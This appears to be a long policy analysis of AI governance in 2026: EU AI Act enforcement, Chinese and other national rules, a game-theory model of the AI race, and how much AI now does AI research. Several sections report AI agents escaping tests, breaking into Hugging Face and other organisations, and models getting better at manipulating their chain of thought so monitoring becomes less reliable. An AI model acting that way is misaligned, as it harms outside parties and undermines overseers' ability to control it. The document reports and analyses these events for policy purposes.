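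Under the safety chapter, a company decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, tests the model against them and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. It must usually bring in independent evaluators. The code also defines "without undue delay" as two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

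Companies can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Meta therefore still has to meet the Act's requirements even though it didn't sign the code. Signing doesn't give a company immunity either, since lawmakers stated in 2026 that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory obeys the law.

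Under the code, developers still write their own risk thresholds, a practice the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* objected to. But European officials can now read those thresholds and demand better ones if they find them inadequate.

### What the Commission can do

The duties for model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, lists the powers that took effect on that date. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate a model itself and require access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93), and fine the provider (Article 101).

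The corrective measures include keeping a model off the European market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that officials could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Act's term for such a demand is "request", but a company that ignores one can be fined.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could owe up to $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

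Unlike Lutnick's export letter, which took Fable offline in June, the Commission's powers are set out in a statute and apply to every large provider, and a company can challenge their use in court. In March 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules, which CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes as combining broad powers of access with structured rights of defence. Because of these safeguards, European proceedings will probably be slower than the letter, which took effect the day Anthropic received it.

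### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a safety component in a machine. Their makers now have until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 to comply, depending on the type of system, instead of August 2026 or August 2027. News coverage often described the amendment as a delay to the AI Act, which is only partly right because the delay concerns high-risk systems rather than the whole Act.

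The Omnibus left unchanged the articles that define systemic risk, set out providers' duties and give the Commission its powers over models. It gave frontier developers no extra time.

Frontier developers face a stronger EU regulator than before in one respect. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. As their supervisor, it can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. These powers cover products rather than models, and officials can enter only premises in the EU, so they could not search a laboratory in San Francisco.

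### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler represents AI companies before the Office and had found it very cooperative until then.

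The harder cases arose from the summer's escapes. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet during tests and hacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

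The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself has said only that it is assessing the replies. By early December it had not publicly fined a frontier developer under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model.

Incident reporting has not worked smoothly. OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brussels has admitted this. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, 高 reports.

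### Do the EU rules reach a model in testing?

The escapes all happened during tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Lawyers quoted in October thought these exclusions put the incidents outside the Commission's powers.

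The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her there was no clear consensus. Gori said the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

The two positions can be reconciled. Once a company sells a model in the EU, it may have to answer for how it handled the risks throughout that model's development, including before the sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading because they treat later versions that a provider makes from the same large pretraining run as one model. An escaped agent might then count as a version of a model already on sale. Much would depend on facts that only the companies know, such as which training run produced the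 agent.

A second, weaker argument for the Commission is that an agent that breaks into another company is undergoing "testing in real world conditions", which the research exclusion does not cover. The Act defines that phrase as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack outsiders.

Even if the Commission wins, a company that never sells a model in Europe faces little risk from it. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, suggest that purely internal use does not count as placing a model on the market if it isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A company that uses a model to do AI research could argue that its work fits this description, and the Commission could reply that the research is essential to the next product. The Act was not written with AI systems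 that build their own successors in mind, and the recitals do not settle the matter.

This is the most important weakness in the European rules, because the model that matters most for recursive self-improvement may be one that no customer ever uses.

### China: permission before public release

China's main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any general chatbot.

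In practice, a company must get its documents accepted before it launches a service, although the formal requirement is only to file them. It submits an assessment of its own service to the local branch of the CAC, along with material such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials try out the model, and the central CAC reviews the application. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The company therefore needs the state's permission to release its service, which neither US federal law nor EU law requires.

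The test is mostly about content. A technical standard from early 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks under headings such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of personal rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A model could meet all these requirements and still be very good at hacking.

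Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Some labels must be visible to users, and others are stored in a file's metadata, where software can find them. The labels help people recognise fake videos but don't affect how capable the next model will be.

The only part of training the rules cover is the data. Developers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and check samples of their training material for forbidden content. But Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without registering it. The measures also fit open-weight models poorly, because they regulate services and a company can publish weights without providing a service.

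Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to frontier risks. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, discusses the loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state in general terms to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it doesn't list tests that a frontier developer has to pass.

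China's rules cover foreign companies that serve the Chinese public. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules, but it has no comparable way to make an American company change how it trains a model.

The Chinese state has more power over companies than these texts set out. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The Communist Party could probably stop a training run at a Chinese company with a phone call, but the registration rules offer no evidence of whether it would want to.

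### South Korea, Britain and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the closest of the three to the European model. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The government's implementing decree adds conditions to the compute threshold, so few systems are likely to qualify. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

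Britain has relied on its existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. The institute has considerable technical skill but no right to enter a laboratory or block a release. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models, but once in government it repeatedly put off the bill.

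Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI. Under the law, businesses should cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but there are no penalties.

| | Public release | Training and internal use | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developer must assess and reduce risks; the Commission can intervene afterwards | Commission claims that duties start with pretraining; lawyers dispute how far they reach | Covered if they supply the EU market |
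| China | Public services need registration first | Rules on training data; research and internal use exempt | Covered if they serve the public in mainland China |
| South Korea | Developer must manage risks above the threshold | Duties cover the system's whole life | Covered; large ones need a representative |
| Britain | Official testing by consent | Official testing by consent | Same general law as for British companies |
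| Japan | Guidance and cooperation, no penalties | Guidance and cooperation, no penalties | Guidance and cooperation, no penalties |

None of the AI laws described here expressly authorises stopping a training run. South Korea's ministry might try to stop one by using its power to halt violations, but only if the company had broken one of the Act's duties, and it would have trouble enforcing an order against a data centre in Texas.

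### What international bodies can require

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Euronews called it the first binding international AI treaty and noted that countries outside Europe can sign it. It binds states that ratify it and could affect companies only through those states. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to deal with those companies through other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and it generally leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

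Article 16 comes close to addressing a halt to AI development. It requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But each state makes that judgement for itself, and the clause concerns uses of AI rather than the training of more capable models.

The United Nations has even less legal force. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. Neither can inspect companies or give them orders. The Security Council can bind countries, but the United States and China each have a veto. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often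 cross borders.

### Too weak or too heavy?

People who find the European rules too weak often point to a lack of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, the year by which some critics expect AI to be unstoppable.

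Pour Demain and other groups also wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that officials should be able to check claims about compute and test results. OpenAI's missing report supports their argument, and so does Harshvardhan Pandit's point to Soares that a company ordered to withdraw a model can announce that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, would rather have regulators prevent the next incident, for instance by restricting a model's internet access until its maker has solved the safety problem.

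In September, journalists asked the European Commission about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of frontier models. The Commission replied that it already had "everything in place". That same month, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to pace the technology, which she probably wouldn't need to do if the AI Act already let her set the pace. The Act can make development more careful, which may slow it, but the Commission has no express power to slow it down.

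The opposite complaint is that the rules hold Europe back. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone major parts of the Act for two years. The EU partly conceded the point in the Omnibus's second recital, which says that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". By March 2026 only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

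This is good evidence that the high-risk rules were a burden, but it is little evidence about the rules for frontier models, which the Omnibus left in place. Those rules apply to a small number of companies, most of them very rich, and overlap with safety work that several already claimed to do. Smaller developers have reason to worry about the 10^25 threshold, because training runs of that size get cheaper as chips improve, so the rules could eventually cover companies without large legal departments.

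Chinese companies have needed the state's permission to offer public chatbots since 2023, yet Moonshot AI largely caught up with the leading American companies in 2026. The requirement evidently did not cripple the industry, and it did not slow the growth of capabilities much either. People who want a slowdown should therefore not expect this kind of requirement to produce one.

Europe's influence over foreign developers depends on how much they want European customers. The threat of losing those customers is serious for an ordinary software company, but a developer that believed it was months away from full recursive self-improvement might accept the loss and keep training. McNeil notes that large European fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump, so the Commission would also have to consider the US government's reaction. The EU can make recklessness expensive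 for a foreign company, but only the government of the country where the computers are located can physically shut them down.

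## Why do developers and governments keep racing while some of them ask for restraint?

Whether AI development is politically unstoppable depends mainly on the United States and China, which have the leading developers. In September 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that the race was going too fast, but their companies kept racing, and the US Treasury secretary said America could not pause.

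### Warnings from inside the companies

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist wrote in an essay, *An Alien Mind*, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.

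Pachocki worries that training teaches a model to behave well in the situations developers anticipated, while a smarter model encounters many others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but crossed other boundaries. Nobody has a theory that predicts such lapses, so developers have to watch for them. OpenAI mainly does this by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. That method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and partly because they are better at manipulating what they write.

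Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until governments or auditors can enforce shared safety standards. But he says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful and trustworthy AI to protect computer networks from other AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported on the day Pachocki's essay appeared that its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of their own.

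Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thinks the companies' safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure they are under, and that researchers see the danger but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Calcalistech's *Gambling with our lives* reports his suggestion that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

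Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, said that more senior employees are generally more worried. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate about something that has never happened, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers would put the chance far lower.

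Critics who suspect that large developers want rules to protect their lead also see such warnings as a way to raise company valuations, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) acknowledges. That motive may explain some statements by executives, but it doesn't explain well why a 27-year-old researcher would give up a career at one of the fastest-growing companies in history.

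### Why Washington will not pause alone

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took the opposite view on the day Coxon resigned. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He claimed there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

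In April, Bessent put the American lead at just three to six months (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). If he is right, the United States could lose its lead by pausing for half a year while Chinese developers carried on. Senator Jim Banks, a fellow Republican, shares his fear of what would follow, warning that China would "seize the moment and dominate us" (Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sen. Banks on AI*, 2026). Bessent also sees the lead as leverage, and said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss safeguards only because of it (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

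This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but it is weak against the coordinated slowdown that most of the worried insiders want. To answer them, Bessent would need to show that China would refuse a joint slowdown or cheat on it. Some Chinese developers are worried too, though they do not set policy for the Communist Party. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, warned in November 2025 that AI could eventually become a "massive challenge to humanity", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*.

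Bessent has since become more open to cooperation. In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that it was desirable to work more closely with China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In November he said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Neither step would slow AI development. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

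### The race as a two-player game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

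| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. So racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both players with zero. A player who races alone can then expect 4(1 − *p*). This is less than 3 when *p* is above 0.25, so neither player would want to break a mutual slowdown. But if B races, A can expect 2(1 − *p*) from racing and only 1 − *p* from slowing. A should still race, because the risk of disaster is the same even if A slows. When *p* is above 0.25, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both slow and one where both race. Which one they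 reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

We can calculate how much trust they need. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. A's expected payoff is 3*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) from slowing and (1 − *p*)(2 + 2*q*) from racing, so slowing is better when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*) / (3*p*).

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Expected payoff from racing alone | Confidence that the rival will slow needed to make slowing worthwhile |
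|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 3.6 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 2.8 | 78% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |

A developer could therefore sincerely believe that racing carries a 10% chance of killing everyone and still find it rational to race. At Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50%, slowing down is as good as racing if there is a one-in-three chance that the rival will cooperate. These comparisons are loose because Hubinger and Irving estimated the total danger from AI, while *p* is the danger that racing adds.

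The results also depend on the payoffs, which are invented. If winning alone is worth 6 instead of 4, *p* has to exceed 0.5 before a mutual slowdown is stable. Bessent seems to think falling behind China would be about as bad as a disaster. If the player who falls behind gets 0 instead of 1, the confidence needed at *p* = 0.4 rises from 50% to 67%. So people who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about racing if they disagree about how bad it would be to lose.

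The model assumes that the players are equally strong, choose once and at the same time, and agree on *p*. It also assumes that a mutual slowdown removes all the danger and that one racer creates as much danger as two. The last assumption probably understates the value of slowing alone, since a company that slows may make its rival more careful by reducing the pressure on it.

In reality there are more than two developers, and a third might keep racing after the first two agree to slow down. Developers also choose repeatedly, which can help them cooperate. If they can check what each other is doing, one can slow a little, see whether the other follows, and speed up again if it does not. The model's most important omission may be that the players can disagree about *p*. If B thinks the chance of disaster is 5%, B will race even if it trusts A completely, and A then has to race as well. Evidence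 that persuades both governments of the danger could therefore matter as much as a treaty.

### Asking the government to change the payoffs

A government can change the payoffs for the companies under its authority. If it imposes a penalty worth more than 1 on any company that races, each company does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does, even if there is no risk of disaster. This is a good reason for someone who works at a racing company to ask for regulation instead of simply stopping.

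In July 2026 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Their statement was called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI also supported the statement but was vaguer about timing, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

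The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main objections: the companies want to capture their regulator, the signatories are naive about China, and the industry could stop the work itself. The last objection is partly answered by the fact that a company that slows alone gives up its position without removing the danger. The objection about China is harder to answer. Congress can penalise OpenAI and Anthropic for racing each other, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Willison notes that Amodei has warned against letting authoritarian governments build more powerful models than America's, so Amodei wants both to control the pace of the race and to stay ahead in it.

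### How much money depends on the race

In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Fortune reported this, along with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would take about 13 years to match these commitments. They make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast, and its managers expect much of that growth to come from better models.

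Many people outside the AI industry also have money at stake. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI's growth, and a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A presidential announcement of a halt could wipe out a lot of retirement savings in an afternoon, and even a credible rumour of one might do the same.

But the prospect of large losses does not give investors the power to block a halt. Governments have imposed heavy losses on companies before, and they can reduce the harm with loans, tax relief or time to renegotiate contracts. Anthropic could also use much of its promised computing power to serve existing models to paying customers. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is small next to its revenue, so its current business comes fairly close to covering its costs, though not to justifying $895 billion.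 A halt would therefore threaten the industry's expected growth, and with it the price of its shares, much more than the services it already sells.

### Military demand

Governments also push developers to keep going because they want AI for their armed forces, and they can punish a company that holds back. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to refuse as well.

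That dispute was about how the military may use AI, not how fast companies develop it. It still resembles the outcome in the payoff table where one company holds back alone and its rivals can take the business. In their letter, the employees tried to get all three companies to hold back together, which is the better outcome in the table. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported the letter as a show of solidarity with Anthropic.

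### Lobbying and campaign money

Some companies have asked for regulation in public and opposed it in legislatures. Axios reports that Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Yet an essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors could enforce. A company may reasonably want one national audit rule instead of fifty, but if Bores is right, legislators have good reason to examine OpenAI's lobbying as well as its chief scientist's essay.

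Bores has a personal stake in this debate, because Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, chose him as its first target in 2025. Its backers, who include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched it with more than $100 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

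Campaign funds on this scale can frighten a member of Congress who has no strong opinion about AI. They work less well on issues voters already care about, because a candidate who takes the money may lose more votes than it gains. Lobbying's power to prevent a halt therefore depends partly on how much voters care about AI.

### Whether political will can grow

In October 2026 the polling partnership AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. This makes it somewhat easier for American politicians to support a slowdown. It doesn't show that most adults would accept the drawbacks of a slowdown, or that they would put the issue ahead of prices or healthcare when they vote. The winners of November's midterm elections don't take their seats until January 2027, so it is too early to judge the elections' effect on AI law.

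Opposition to data centres has already changed policy. State lawmakers are introducing restrictions at a record pace after years of offering tax breaks, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order that requires developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs, the environment and jobs. They also need local approval before the state's environmental regulator will review their applications. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI’s Economic Reckoning* that by July the push for a moratorium on new data centres was "going mainstream" among House Democrats.

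These campaigns show that ordinary voters can obstruct some of the richest companies in the world, despite the president's opposition. But most of the local campaigners object to electricity bills, water use and noise. A developer can meet those objections by paying for its own power plant, or by building in another state or abroad, and then train any model it likes. A moratorium would slow the growth of American computing power, which might slow AI progress, but it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in existing data centres.

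Opinion inside the industry has shifted as well. In 2023, the people calling for a pause were mostly outsiders. Three years later, a sitting chief scientist and more than a thousand employees support being able to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Such a large shift is some evidence against the claim that political will can never return.

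### New models and existing ones

People mostly depend on the AI models they have now, though this dependence is often the main reason for thinking that AI's soft point of no return is near or already past. A government could ban training more capable models and leave every current service running, as both Jaan Tallinn's proposal and Coxon's would do. Nobody would lose a chatbot they were attached to, and no hospital or bank would have to rebuild its software.

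Withdrawing existing systems is harder, but the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June shows that it is possible. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration this caused across the cybersecurity and technology industries. According to DHInsights, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, accepted that the models' hacking abilities were a legitimate concern but warned against cutting off Americans who need the best tools for defence. The complaints did not stop the government from acting, but they may have helped shorten the suspension.

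But this was an easy case. Anthropic's other models stayed online, competitors' models were available, and customers had had little time to build their work around the two withdrawn models. Withdrawing every frontier model at once would do far more damage, and the potential damage will grow as companies replace staff and older software with AI.

A ban on new models would also do harm. Investors would lose much of the growth they have paid for, patients might wait longer for treatments, and defenders would have to rely on current tools. The harm to defenders would be much greater if China or a secret project carried on, which is where Bessent's argument applies, than if the ban covered everyone and kept better models from attackers too.

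Dependence therefore makes new development harder to halt, but not impossible, and it protects existing systems more than future ones. This distinction weakens the longer a halt is delayed, because each new model a company releases becomes another system that customers do not want to lose. Rivalry with China is a more serious obstacle. The US government can compensate investors and let people keep their current chatbots, but it cannot decide on its own what China will do.

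## Is 2030 a plausible deadline?

People who name 2030 usually expect AI to do most AI research before then. They argue models would then improve so fast that a law would be out of date before it took effect.

### Slow laws and fast releases

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. California took about a year to introduce SB 53, pass it and bring it into force. New York will have taken nearly two years to do the same with the RAISE Act. Bills now pending in Congress will lapse when its two-year term ends in early January 2027, unless they pass first. Only two more full Congresses will sit before the end of 2030.

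OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a first group of customers on 26 June 2026, followed it with GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Not every release is a big advance, but several come out in the time it takes to make even a quick state law.

Governments can also act much faster than legislatures. Lutnick's export letter took Fable 5 offline the day it arrived. A law that gave an agency a standing power to halt dangerous models would not need rewriting for each new one. The argument from speed is therefore strong against detailed rules that lawmakers update one at a time, but weaker against broad powers granted in advance.

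### How much of the research AI already does

Much of the public data comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Writing code is only part of research. A researcher also has to choose an experiment, wait for chips to run it and decide whether to believe the result. Some of the new code goes into tools and clean-up jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic concedes that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and that human code review has become a bottleneck.

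The extra code is probably still quite valuable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A comment on Kwa's post helps explain the reasoning. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. Even if coding now took no time, their output could only double, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code means either that they have found ways to substitute code for other work or that much of the code has little value.

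Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with having no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the March survey as mostly capturing "vibes".

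Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

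Anthropic tested research judgement by taking 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asking models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

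OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The company's November figures suggest that the intern is unreliable. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models. The November post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks the number of experiments and lines of code changed as well, but both can rise without anyone learning more.

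### What METR's task lengths measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Researchers give an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, then find the task length at which it should succeed half the time. This length is the agent's "time horizon". An agent with a 12-hour time horizon may take much less than 12 hours to finish a task of that length. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the problem, so an employee who already knew the code might also need far less than 12 hours.

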